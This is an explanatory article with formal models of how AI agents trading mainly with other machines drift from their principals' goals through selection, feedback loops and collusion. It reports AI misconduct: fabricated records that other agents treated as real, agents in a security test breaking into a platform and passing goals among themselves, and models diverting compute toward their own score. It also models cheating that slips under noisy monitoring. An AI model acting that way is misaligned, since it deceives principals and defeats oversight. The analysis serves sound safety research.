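# Keeping AI agents aligned with human goals when they deal mainly with other machines

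## Agents that take their signals from other machines

An AI agent is a computer program that works on a task over many steps, choosing and taking actions itself. Most of the newer ones run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which takes in and produces text. People already use agents to write software, answer customers, book travel and shop. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

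Aligning an agent means getting it to do what its principal wants. Developers train most of the underlying models for conversation with a single user, who can object when an answer goes wrong. But an agent that buys or sells spends much of its time dealing with other software. It acts on machine signals, which are inputs that other programs produced, such as prices, offers, messages and ratings. No person may have looked at any of them. The worry is that such an agent can depart from what people asked of it even though nobody changed its instructions and a test of that agent alone would show no fault.

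### From instruction to action

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes an LLM agent as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on the task, acts, observes the outcome, and repeats. The model itself only produces text. Software called the harness turns that text into actions, such as a search or a payment, and turns the results back into text for the model to read. Other software, called the scaffold, supplies tools and memory.

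The principal's instruction enters this loop as a few lines of text near the start, and everything the agent receives afterwards is added as text too. After forty rounds of searching and negotiating, the instruction may be twenty words among many thousands. Reid and colleagues list losing track of the task over long contexts among the known weaknesses of LLMs. They also describe a "specification-execution gap", the difference between what a principal meant and how the agent interprets the words while running. They add that models are generally not trained to question the authority behind a prompt. An agent can therefore treat a message from another program as having authority that the principal never gave it.

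### One purchase, input by input

Suppose someone asks their household's buying agent for a quiet dishwasher under €600, delivered by the end of next week. The agent draws up a shortlist and negotiates with a shop's selling agent, which can quote prices, offer discounts and bundle products within limits the shop's manager set. The two agents agree on a price of €570, which includes an extended warranty that nobody in the household mentioned.

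| Input to the buying agent | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The request | A person in the household |
| Notes on past purchases | A program, recording earlier choices by people and by the agent |
| Ranked list of shops and models | A search program |
| Product descriptions | A person or a program; the text rarely shows which |
| Star ratings and a summary of reviews | A program, condensing reviews of which people wrote at least some |
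| Opening price | The shop's pricing program, which reads rival shops' prices |
| Stock level and delivery date | Warehouse software |
| Counter-offers, including the warranty | The selling agent |
| Clearance of the payment | A payment firm's fraud-checking program |
| Final approval | A person, if the household kept that step |

People contribute two instructions to the whole sale, and perhaps one approval. Of the buying agent's ten inputs, one certainly came from a person in the household, and a second did only if the household chose to approve the order. The selling agent has the manager's price floor, which may be months old, and otherwise works from bids, rival prices, demand forecasts and stock counts, all produced by software.

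The price of €570 meets the request as written. It is harder for both the agent and the household to tell whether it is a good price, because the agent can compare it only with other shops' prices, and programs that watch one another may have set those too.

### Drift, feedback loops and collusion

An agent, or a whole population of agents, drifts when its behaviour gradually departs from what the principals specified. Suppose the household's agent also buys the groceries and keeps notes on which offers closed without trouble. After some months it may favour shops whose selling agents agree quickly over cheaper shops, even though no single order looks wrong and the instruction to buy cheaply hasn't changed.

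In a feedback loop, one agent's output changes another's input, and the effect returns to the first. Suppose two sellers of the same item use pricing programs, one that always prices 1% below its rival and one that always prices 10% above. Each round multiplies both prices by 0.99 × 1.10, an increase of about 9%, so they nearly double in eight rounds. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2011 case in which two simple pricing bots on Amazon, each responding to the other, ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook.

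Collusion is coordination among agents that benefits them or their owners at the expense of others. It is explicit when the parties communicate or agree, and tacit when they do neither. For example, two shops' selling agents might each learn that the other matches any price cut within seconds. Cutting prices then gains nothing, so neither agent does it, and buyers pay more than they would under competition even though the shops exchanged no messages. Hammond and colleagues warn that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not apply to AI agents, whose ways of communicating can differ greatly from human ones. It can also be hard to ascribe intent to a simple trading algorithm, which matters wherever a law against collusion depends on intent.

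Price records alone may not be enough to tell a runaway loop from collusion, because prices rise in both. Colluding sellers profit from the increase, but nobody profits from a textbook priced at $24 million, and the owners of the two bots would presumably have welcomed a warning.

### Why sound agents can fail as a group

A developer tests a single agent by picking a set of situations, running the agent on them and scoring what it does. In a market, nobody picks the situations, because each agent's inputs depend on the other agents' outputs, which depend in turn on what that agent just did. The rule "price 10% above the rival" is harmless in any test where the rival's price stays fixed, because the fault arises only from how the two agents respond to each other.

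Hammond and colleagues used simulated driving to show that training each agent more carefully on its own rules can make the group perform worse. They trained one model (a version of GPT-3.5) on the American convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of moving left. A separate vision model described each road scene to both. Without this training, the models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. The trained pair failed in 31 of 40, although both had the same goal and each followed a rule that works well among drivers who share it. The experimenters deliberately created the conflict and used old models and a small number of runs, so the 77.5% failure rate doesn't indicate how often such conflicts occur.

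Adding a second agent to check the first helps less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation by Kim and co-workers of more than 350 LLMs, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Other group failures appear only after many rounds of interaction, so a question-and-answer test would miss them. Some would be missed by any test the owner set. A selling agent that has learned to keep prices high would score very well on its shop's tests, and the buyers' agents would each correctly find the lowest price on offer, but they would all overpay.

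Hammond and colleagues sort such failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate:

- Miscoordination is failure among agents that share an objective, as with the two drivers. One household agent might order the dishwasher for Thursday while another books the plumber for Tuesday.
- Conflict arises when objectives differ and the agents reach an outcome that they could have improved on for at least one of them at no cost to the rest. A buying and a selling agent that haggle until the sale collapses, though both principals would have accepted €580, are in conflict in this sense.
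- Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as between the selling agents of rival shops.

Drift and feedback loops are processes that don't belong to any one of the three types of failure: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Hammond and colleagues list feedback loops among the risk factors that can lead to all three. Separating the types is most useful for working out which problems better models will fix. The same researchers expect miscoordination to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They do not expect this of conflict and collusion, where greater skill can make the results worse. Aligning every agent with its own principal isn't enough either, because principals' interests differ, and an agent that serves a shop faithfully will press the household for more money.

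### Who can set the rules

The possible responses to a failing group of agents depend on who has authority over its members. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, so it can set each agent's objective, read all the logs and switch the whole system off. The dishwasher shop's internal agents, such as one for pricing and one for stock, are governed this way. Under federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace for buying and selling agents. Each organisation governs its own agents and relies on the agreement, or on the marketplace operator, for the rest. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. An example is a buying agent that searches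 the web and deals with whatever shop it finds. Its only protection against an unknown counterpart is to verify what it can and limit what it could lose. The risks of the more closely governed settings are also present in the looser ones.

Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a looser setting by choosing to operate there, but this is hard to reconcile with their own caution. A shop may build a chat service for human customers and govern every part of it, and then a customer sends an agent instead of typing. The shop is now dealing with a program it does not control, although nobody there chose to.

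Someone with full authority may still not compare the result with the task. Reid and colleagues call this omission a task verification gap. People or programs check each agent's piece of work, but no one checks the system's final output against what the user originally asked for. They argue that the agents' shared conventions can then drift. The agents adapt to one another's vocabulary, to files in a common folder, and to a working interpretation of the assignment. Each agent reasons validly from the material it has, but that material gradually stops matching the facts or the principal's intent.

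One example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, in which agents from several companies each have a computer, email and memory and share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name in the shared folder. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents spent four days searching, more than eight hours each, and one tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox.

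This is a single episode in a loosely supervised experiment, and it began with a fabrication, so it is not a pure case of gradual drift. People repeatedly told the agents that there was no list, but the agents kept looking until a person stepped in to stop them, so a lack of checking does not fully explain the drift. A correction sent as one more message may influence agents less than a file they can all open and the memories they each keep.

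### How much agents deal with one another now

There is no good figure for how much buying and selling happens with LLM agents on both sides, or for how much LLM agents trade with one another in financial markets, where simpler algorithms have long operated. The available numbers measure related activity, usually orders that an agent placed with a shop, whether or not the shop also used one.

AI agents place few shopping orders. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to a New York Times report cited in Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). Stripe had processed $40 billion in payments over the same days of 2025, so unless its business shrank, agents accounted for at most about one dollar in 2,000. According to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday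 by Storm* (2026), autonomous agents made less than 1% of transactions over the period.

Growth from this low base is very fast. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running tally that the fraud-prevention company Forter compiles from its own network of merchants, put agent-placed orders in the last days of November at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. The total could still be tiny, and Stripe's sum suggests that it is. The average agent order came to $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases.

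In the week of 23 November, 80% of the agent orders that Forter counted went through shops' ordinary web pages, where the agent clicks and fills in forms as a person would. The other 20% used a commerce protocol, a standard through which the shop's software gives the agent direct access to its checkout. In early September, only 15% had gone through web pages. The change followed the arrival of Meta's agent Muse, which uses ordinary pages and was placing 53% of agent orders by late November. Neither route requires the shop to have an agent that bargains. But a pricing program may have set the price on a web page, so a buying agent can depend heavily on machine signals without interacting with another agent.

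Larger published figures measure something other than orders placed by agents. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026), for example, forecasts that "AI-driven commerce" will make up roughly 3% of US online sales in 2026 and 15% by 2030. Forter distinguishes orders placed by agents from traffic that AI assistants refer to shops and from sales in which AI played any part. Treating either of the last two as agent orders overstates the role of agents many times over.

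The evidence from inside companies comes from interviews, not counts. After consulting marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, Reid and colleagues reported that in mid-2026 organisations often had several agents but rarely connected them by design. The main exception was coding tools that launch helper agents. Otherwise, agents came into contact by accident, through a shared document or calendar, or when a consumer's agent was the "user" of a company's customer service.

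There are few real markets of agents to observe, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models, controlled experiments and simulated marketplaces. Less comes from records of deployed systems. Researchers have begun to test countermeasures, but most of the infrastructure and law proposed for agent markets is still untried.

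## Formal models of drift under competition

Competition could cause drift without any agent changing its behaviour. Suppose some agents spend more of their earnings on serving people while others spend more on growing, and the agents that grow faster make up more of the next generation. The population then shifts towards agents that do less for people. Some researchers have formalised this argument mathematically, and others present it as a narrative about the whole economy.

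In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) proves the results that bear most directly on groups of agents. Chassang examines whether agents could stop the drift themselves by refusing to deal with other agents that neglect people.

### The farming game

In Chassang's game, each agent runs a farm that grows either barley or hops. Every round, each barley farm meets a random hops farm. If both agents agree to trade, each gets one unit of beer, and if either refuses, both get nothing. An agent then sends a share *s* of its beer to humans and invests the remaining 1 − *s* in expansion. Some farms die each round, and the survivors compete for the vacant places, each with a chance proportional to its investment. A new farm inherits the rules of the farm that won the place.

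These rules represent a constitution, the written principles that an agent's makers tell it to follow. Each agent can read its partner's rules before deciding whether to trade. Humans write the first generation's rules and have no control after that.

For a large population, Chassang uses the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory:

rate of change of a type's share = its share × (*f* − *f̄*) / *f̄*

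Here *f* is the type's fitness, the average amount of beer an agent of that type invests, counting refused trades as zero, and *f̄* is the average fitness of the whole population. One unit of time is the average life of a farm.

In one example, *s* = 0.5 and 99% of the population are altruists, who share half their beer and trade with anyone. The other 1% are selfish agents, who share nothing. An altruist invests 0.5 and a selfish agent invests 1, so the average investment is 0.505. Over an average lifetime, a selfish agent wins 1.98 new farms and an altruist wins 0.99. The selfish agents' share of the population more than doubles in that time.

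The game assumes that serving people slows an agent's growth and gives it nothing in return. Chassang notes that this makes the problem harder than the one human societies face. The practice of punishing cheats can spread among humans because cooperation strengthens the whole group, whereas a group of agents grows more slowly if they all serve people.

### Refusing to trade

Suppose the altruists become enforcers, who share and also refuse to trade with any agent that doesn't. A lone selfish agent then has no one to trade with and dies out. But an agent that shares without checking its partners does just as well as the enforcers while everyone around it shares. Such agents can therefore accumulate, and a selfish agent can then survive by trading with them. A second rule, to refuse partners who don't check, would deter agents from skipping the checks, but nothing would remove agents that follow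 the first rule without enforcing the second.

Chassang's first proposition covers every finite chain of this kind. Agents that drop the topmost rule lose no partners, because nobody checks for that rule. Their numbers therefore never fall back relative to those of the agents they came from, and the population doesn't return to where it started. The proposition also shows that an all-selfish population is stable. A newcomer that shares half its beer grows at half the speed of its neighbours, and one that enforces the rules refuses every partner it meets. Chassang takes selfishness to be the natural endpoint once a finite chain starts to unravel, which is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish that every such population gets there.

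Chassang's "norm enforcer" closes the gap with a rule that also covers itself. The norm enforcer shares, applies every check in the chain, and refuses any partner whose rules are weaker than its own, including a partner that lacks this refusal rule. An agent that drops any of these behaviors loses all its partners at once. Chassang proves in the second proposition that a population of norm enforcers repels any rare mutant.

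The proof also shows how rare the selfish mutants must be for norm enforcers to grow faster. If selfish agents make up a share *u* of the population, they can trade only with one another, so each invests *u* on average. Norm enforcers also trade only with one another, and each invests (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*). The enforcers grow faster as long as *u* is below (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*), which is one third when *s* = 0.5.

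### When mutations keep coming

The second proposition considers one small invasion. In practice, agents may keep rewriting their rules, and a run of bad luck could carry the selfish share past a third. For the third proposition, Chassang therefore takes a finite population of *N* farms with two types, norm enforcers and selfish agents, and gives every farm a small chance of switching type each round. One farm is replaced at a time. When switches are rare, the population is nearly always all one type or all the other, so its long-run behaviour depends on how often a single mutant's line takes over:

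- a selfish mutant among enforcers succeeds with probability (1/(2 − *s*))^(*N* − 1)
- an enforcer among selfish agents succeeds with probability ((1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*))^(*N* − 1)

With ten farms and *s* = 0.5, the selfish mutant succeeds about once in 38 attempts and the enforcer once in 19,683. In the long run, the population consists of enforcers about (0.5)^9, or 0.2%, of the time. Selfish mutants have better odds because selfish agents start to grow faster once they have a third of the farms, while enforcers need two thirds.

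The result is very sensitive to how much people take. Chassang's formulas give these values:

| Share sent to humans | Selfish share that enforcers can repel | Enforcers' long-run share, 10 farms | Enforcers' long-run share, 100 farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | just under 50% | 48% | 27% |
| 10% | 47% | 28% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 33% | 0.2% | effectively zero |

These figures don't measure how long the decline takes. With 100 farms and *s* = 0.5, a selfish mutant takes over a population of enforcers about once in 3 × 10^17 attempts. If mutations were rare, a population that began as enforcers would stay that way for far longer than any practical timescale. Frequent mutation speeds up the collapse because many selfish agents can appear together. Chassang also assumes that agents switch in both directions equally often, but calls this probably optimistic because there are many more ways to weaken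 a principle than to rediscover it.

### Enforcers that bide their time

Norm enforcers do badly when they are a minority because they keep sharing and refusing most of their potential partners. Chassang's fourth proposition concerns "pragmatic" enforcers, which adjust their behavior to their share of the population. They trade with everyone while their share is below a first threshold, which is at least one half. They send nothing to humans until their share reaches a second threshold, above which they gradually raise the amount to the full *s*. Pragmatic agents never grow more slowly than selfish ones, whatever the population mix, if the second threshold is at least as high as the first and at least 1/(2 − *s*), which is two thirds at *s* = 0.5.

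Chassang proves that under rare mutation such agents make up the whole population at least half the time, for any number of farms. With ten farms, *s* = 0.5 and the thresholds from Chassang's numerical check (50%, 85% for starting to share and 95% for sharing in full), the same formulas give a figure of 99%, well above this guarantee. A single pragmatic mutant takes over a selfish population about one time in seven.

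When pragmatic agents are in the minority, they behave exactly like selfish ones, and people get nothing from them. They also have no growth advantage at that point, so any recovery starts by chance. They need to know their own share of the population, and anyone who could falsify that figure could stop them from sharing. The proof covers only two types of agent, though Chassang's calculations with a third, the plain altruist, support the same conclusion. In a simulation with LLM agents, sharing stayed higher under a pragmatic constitution than under the others, but it still declined.

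### Hidden principles

All four propositions assume that agents can read one another's real rules. Chassang acknowledges that, although Anthropic publishes a detailed constitution for its Claude models, outsiders would struggle to check that a model applies it to every key decision.

The game can be extended to include selfish agents that recite the norm enforcers' rules. Suppose enforcers detect these impostors with probability *d*. While they are rare, each impostor invests 1 − *d* on average, compared with 1 − *s* for an enforcer, so impostors spread whenever *d* is less than *s*. To stop them from spreading, enforcers must catch more than half of them if people take half the beer, but only slightly more than a tenth if people take a tenth.

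Small cheats are harder to catch, and Ely and Szentes (2024) prove a result about them in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. Their model is of a different economy, where people still own the firms, buy the machines and control the electricity. Each machine's software sets how many new machines it builds before it starts making goods for people, and every new machine carries a copy of that software. In an efficient economy each machine builds exactly one replacement, but a mutant builds more.

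Their three theorems differ in what buyers can see:

- If buyers can read the software, an efficient economy can be stable. The price of over-reproducing machines falls, firms give them less electricity, and they die out.
- If buyers can't tell machines apart, the mutants get as much electricity as the rest and spread. The only stable outcome is one in which machines make nothing but machines and people consume nothing.
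- If buyers see a noisy measure of how many copies a machine made, the outcome is the same as if they saw nothing, however small the noise.

The third theorem holds because a machine that cheats by a small enough amount gains more than it risks. Suppose the measurement is never off by more than 10% and larger errors are steadily rarer (a triangular distribution). A machine that makes 1% too many copies is then caught about 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers destroy all its copies each time it is caught, its line still grows by about 0.5% per generation. If the error is never more than 1%, the fastest a mutant's line can grow under the same penalty is about 0.005% per generation. In this model, better monitoring could delay the collapse for a very long time, but it doesn't prevent it.

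The proof also depends on how the errors are distributed. If all errors within 10% are equally likely, the same machine can be detected 5% of the time and the proof fails. Ely and Szentes exclude this case by assuming that the probability of an error changes smoothly. Their theorem is about cheating masked by smoothly distributed errors, and it would not apply to a check with a sharp cut-off, such as an exact count of copies.

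### One farm that needs no partner

Refusing to trade threatens only an agent that needs trading partners. Chassang concedes that agents can't police one another if production becomes heavily concentrated, for example if one owner grows both the barley and the hops. Chassang thinks it matters less if a few companies supply most of the language models, because agents built on the same model can still follow different rules.

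That reply may not hold when many agents run on the same model. The propositions assume that farms mutate independently, and the one-third limit protects enforcers because so many independent mutations rarely coincide. If one company's model ran half the agents, a single faulty update could push the selfish share past a third at once.

### Who chooses which agents to copy

In the farming game, an agent that grows is copied automatically. Boudry and Friederich (2025) object to arguments of this kind in *The Selfish Machine*. They argue that people choose which AI systems to copy and can select for traits such as docility and obedience, which makes the process closer to dog breeding than to natural selection, even in a ruthless market. But they agree that AI systems that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision could be a grave danger.

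The objection limits how far Chassang's propositions apply to the present, because the game removes human choice at the start. It has less force against Ely and Szentes, whose buyers choose every machine and still pick the wrong ones because they can't see the difference. Copying may also need less permission than breeding. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chassang points out that the agents passed goals and techniques to one another through a shared message board, though the published reports don't describe them making full copies of themselves. No person had selected those goals and techniques for copying.

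### Customers who pay

A shop's selling agent gets its income from buyers. If people pay for good service, serving them brings in the money the agent uses to grow, and the central assumption of the farming game does not hold.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested a version of this with groups of 20 LLM agents that earned money by answering arithmetic problems. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by altered copies of the most profitable ones. When agents were fined for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When they instead paid for the length of their output and errors cost nothing, accuracy fell to 10%. Nobody had told the agents the payment rules, so they couldn't have been gaming them. The task was narrow and all the agents used one model, but the lesson for the objection is fairly clearly that competition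 preserves the service that customers can judge and pay for, and may destroy the rest.

Customers can also reward the wrong behaviour. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over audiences and found that the models became misaligned even when instructed to stay truthful. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a more hopeful theoretical result, proving that a user who consults several competing AI providers can get her best possible outcome if the providers' interests, taken together, line up suitably with hers and each provider takes its rivals into account.

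Prices may restrain agents even when no customer is watching them. In Pinter (2026), *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, an agent divides a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises its own score. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, firms hire fewer people and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable. Each agent partly values its firm's profit, so it then has less reason to divert. This restraint weakens if diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that wipes out profits but not the agent's score, and the economy can then settle at either low or high diversion. Pinter asked frontier LLMs for plausible parameter values. With their central estimates, the model has a single outcome with fairly low diversion, but this is weak evidence about real firms. The model also keeps agents' objectives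 fixed, so it shows how markets restrain a given amount of misalignment but not whether selection would increase it.

### When the customers are machines too

Consumer demand protects people's interests only while people have money to spend. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that consumer spending is about 70% of the United States economy and pay for labour is about 60%. Firms serve people because people buy their products, and most people have money to buy them because firms need their work. If AI systems replace that work, wages shrink, and human preferences have less influence on what the economy produces.

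Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people stay rich in absolute terms, through investments or state payments, while a growing part of the economy serves AI systems. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues expect politics to offer little protection, because companies that gain from automation can use their wealth to influence the state, and a state that taxes AI profits depends less on its citizens.

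This is a chain of conditional claims, with no model to show how fast the links operate or whether some are too weak to matter. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in the scenario only makes things worse. People in it lose their jobs and influence without organising any meaningful opposition, which is hard to reconcile with the history of technology. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that each system's decline would weaken people's ability to use the others. Neither argument can settle how much resistance to expect, because that is a question about politics.

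*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a hypothetical economy in which companies automate their management to keep up with competitors. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, because they negotiate faster than firms run by people, and they gradually form a self-sufficient "production web". People receive cheap goods for a time and can't easily show that anyone is harming them. Eventually the web uses up resources that people need to live.

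Critch tells the story three times, changing whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether banks fall behind or automate too. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure to produce drives each version, whichever company takes each step. Aligning or shutting down one firm's system would therefore not be enough to prevent it. But the three versions don't prove that the ending is robust, because Critch assumes in each that competitive pressure prevails.

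The weak point is the step where a firm stops serving its owners. An AI that does what its firm's shareholders want should be able to produce at full speed and still give them the proceeds. One possible explanation is that boards give up their regular checks because the checks slow the firm down, and each board would rather keep them but can't get its rivals to do the same. If so, the firms are failing to reach an agreement they all want, and a rule binding every firm could fix that.

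### An equation for drift

Drift can also come from a shortage of checking, with no selection at all. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, write τ for how well AI systems are aligned, from 0 to 1, and let it change as follows:

dτ/dt = (1 − τ)*T* − τηΔ*m*

*T* is the human time spent steering and checking the systems. Δ*m* is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check, or zero if the difference is negative. The constant η sets how fast unchecked systems drift. Alignment settles where the two terms balance, at *T*/(*T* + ηΔ*m*). With η = 1 and Δ*m* = 0.4, spending a tenth of human time on oversight holds alignment at 20%, and spending half holds it at 56%.

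The steady state follows from the equation, but Catalini and colleagues assume the equation itself. They give it in two forms, and in the earlier one the pull towards misalignment doesn't depend on how aligned the systems already are. They offer no measurement of η, so the two percentages only illustrate the algebra. They also warn that using AI to check AI would only appear to close the gap and would raise η, because models share errors. Competition enters only through their surrounding argument that a firm that skips the checking saves money now and leaves much of the risk to everyone else. The equation has no term for it.

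## Formal models of feedback loops and collusion

Feedback loops can make agents depart from their principals' wishes much faster than selection can, because no agent has to grow or die out first. Two fixed pricing rules are enough to create such a loop. Textbook collusion requires more, because each seller must be able to see a rival's price cut and punish it. But in other models, prices rise without any threat of punishment because rival sellers consult the same AI model or because one seller's program learns from another's fixed policy.

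### Loop gain

Two Amazon pricing bots pushed the price of an out-of-print biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, to nearly $24 million. A researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to buy a copy in spring 2011. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91, according to Eisen's *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). The other cost about $2.2 million, according to Now I Know's *The Making of a Million-Dollar Fly*.

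The Register (2011) quotes the rules that Eisen worked out by watching the two sellers, profnath and bordeebook. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

This factor is the loop gain, the amount by which a change is multiplied on each pass round the loop. Three rounds multiply a price by about 2.04, so the prices doubled roughly every three days. Ten rounds multiply it by 10.8, which takes $2.2 million to the $23.7 million peak that Eisen saw on 18 April. The next day, Eisen recorded, profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much. Somebody had apparently reset one price, but bordeebook's rule was still running.

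Prices in a loop can settle if at least one seller's rule includes a term that doesn't depend on the rival's price, such as the seller's own costs. Suppose shop A charges €300 plus half of shop B's price for a dishwasher, and shop B charges 90% of A's price. The gain is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the prices settle at about €545 and €491. If a typing error adds €100 to A's price, €45 of the error remains after the next round, then €20, then €9. But if A adds 1.2 times B's price instead of half of it, the gain is 1.08. No pair of positive prices then satisfies both rules, and prices climb until someone stops them.

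After *n* rounds, a disturbance is *g*ⁿ times its original size, where *g* is the gain. It dies out if *g* is between −1 and 1, and grows if *g* is outside that range. A negative gain makes prices overshoot, up in one round and down in the next. When the rules aren't simple multiples, the gain can vary with the price level, and the condition holds only near a resting point.

The gain measures growth per round, so the damage also depends on how fast the programs reprice. At a gain of 1.268, a book's price rises from $35.54 to $23.7 million in about 56 rounds, which takes eight weeks at one round a day and less than a minute at one round a second.

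### Models that retrain on their own effects

The bookselling programs followed fixed rules, but the owners of many predictive models retrain them on new data, which the models may already have influenced.

Suppose a bank predicts which loan applicants will default. Without any effect from the predictions, 70% of applicants in one group would default and 30% in another, so each group's rate has a gap of 20 percentage points from 50%. The bank charges applicants more when it predicts a higher risk, and the extra interest pushes some of them into default. If this adds a fifth of the predicted gap to the original 20 points, the loop gain is 0.2. A model trained on the original data predicts a gap of 20 points. Once the bank uses it, the real gap becomes 24 points, so the next model predicts 24, the one after that predicts 24.8, and the predictions settle at 25.

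The settled model is accurate, since it predicts that 75% of the riskier group will default and 75% now do. But the model caused five of those percentage points, and more retraining would never reveal this because the data would keep matching the prediction. The arithmetic follows a biased-coin example in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which also derives the model with the smallest squared error once its own influence counts. With the bank's numbers, that model predicts default rates of 83% and 17% for the two groups, and the real rates become about 77% and 23%. Its squared error is lower than the settled model's because outcomes far from 50% are easier to predict. An agent that seeks only accuracy can therefore reduce its error by making people more predictable.

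Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for retraining to settle. It uses three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, is how far the data move for a given change in the model.
- β is how sharply the slope of the model's error can change when the model or the data change.
- γ is how strongly the error curves upwards around the best model, which determines how firmly the data pin that model down.

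Retraining two models, each on the data it produces, multiplies the difference between them by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio caps the loop gain. When the ratio is below 1, retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting point. When it is 0.5, ten retrainings shrink the remaining distance to that model about a thousandfold. The stable model is also close to the best achievable one if ε is small and the error function is well behaved.

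Above the limit, retraining may never settle. For example, if an app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers fill it, and if it predicts a jam, they stay away, so each retrained model reverses the last one's prediction. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple case in which the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. They prove that for any ratio of 1 or more, some systems fail to converge, but not that all do.

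The same condition applies when people or programs alter themselves to get a better score. In Perdomo and colleagues' credit-scoring simulation, applicants can change features such as how many credit lines they have, and ε is larger when these changes are easier to make. Easy changes therefore make a loop more sensitive, which suggests a difficulty for markets of agents. A selling agent can rewrite a product description with almost no effort whenever the buyers' ranking model changes.

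Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that retraining can converge however strongly the model influences its target, as long as the target keeps some component that the model doesn't affect, such as the intrinsic quality of an item. The method needs a suitable penalty on the model's parameters, and it recovers the direction of the independent component but not its size. A program that ranks shops could, in principle, get the order right with even a little independent evidence of quality.

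The other result uses a mixture of models instead of a single stable one. The owner picks at random from the successive models that a learning method produces. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo showed that certain learning methods make this mixture stable however the data change in response. Stable here means that no single model would do noticeably better on the data that the mixture generates. As with the bank's accurate model, stability doesn't guarantee that people are served well.

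### Rival sellers with one adviser

Cao and Hu (2026), in *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, apply the retraining loop to two competing sellers who take pricing advice from the same AI model. The first version of their paper, *LLM Collusion* (2026), sets out the game in full. Each seller charges either a high or a low price. In their main example, one seller's profit per round is:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
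|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 3 | 1.5 |
| Seller charges low | 3.5 | 2 |

A low price earns 0.5 more whatever the rival charges, so two sellers who each maximized their own profit would both charge the low price and earn 2.

In each round, the shared model is in a high-price mode with some probability, called the propensity, and otherwise in a low-price mode. Each seller separately receives advice that matches the mode with a certain probability, called the output fidelity. The provider then retrains the model on both sellers' results, raising the propensity if high-price advice earned more on average than low-price advice.

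High-price advice can come out ahead in this comparison because the two sellers tend to receive it together. Suppose the propensity is 50% and the fidelity is 85%. A seller told to charge high faces a high-price rival 74.5% of the time and earns 2.62 on average. A seller told to charge low usually faces a low-price rival and earns 2.38. The provider concludes that high prices are more profitable, although either seller would have earned 0.5 more by charging low each time it was told to charge high. The learning rule misses this because it compares only what sellers earned after each kind of advice, without estimating what they would have earned by departing from it.

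Whether the loop can sustain high prices depends on the fidelity. If *r* stands for half the profit each seller earns when both charge high (1.5 here), the threshold is

½ × (1 + √((2 − *r*)/*r*))

or about 0.789. Below it, retraining always drives the propensity to zero. Above it, there are two resting points. At a fidelity of 85%, a propensity that starts below 15.4% falls to zero, and one that starts above 15.4% moves to 84.6%, where the sellers earn an average of 2.74 each. Near the dividing line the loop pushes small differences apart, and near the two resting points it shrinks them. With perfect fidelity, prices go all the way up from any starting point except a propensity of exactly zero.

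Random errors in the training data work against high prices in this example. Cao and Hu simulated 20 runs for each batch size, starting at a propensity of 50%. With retraining after every round, 15% of runs ended at high prices, compared with 70%, 95% and 100% for batches of 4, 16 and 64 rounds. A provider that retrains rarely, on a lot of data, removes the random errors that might have returned the market to competition.

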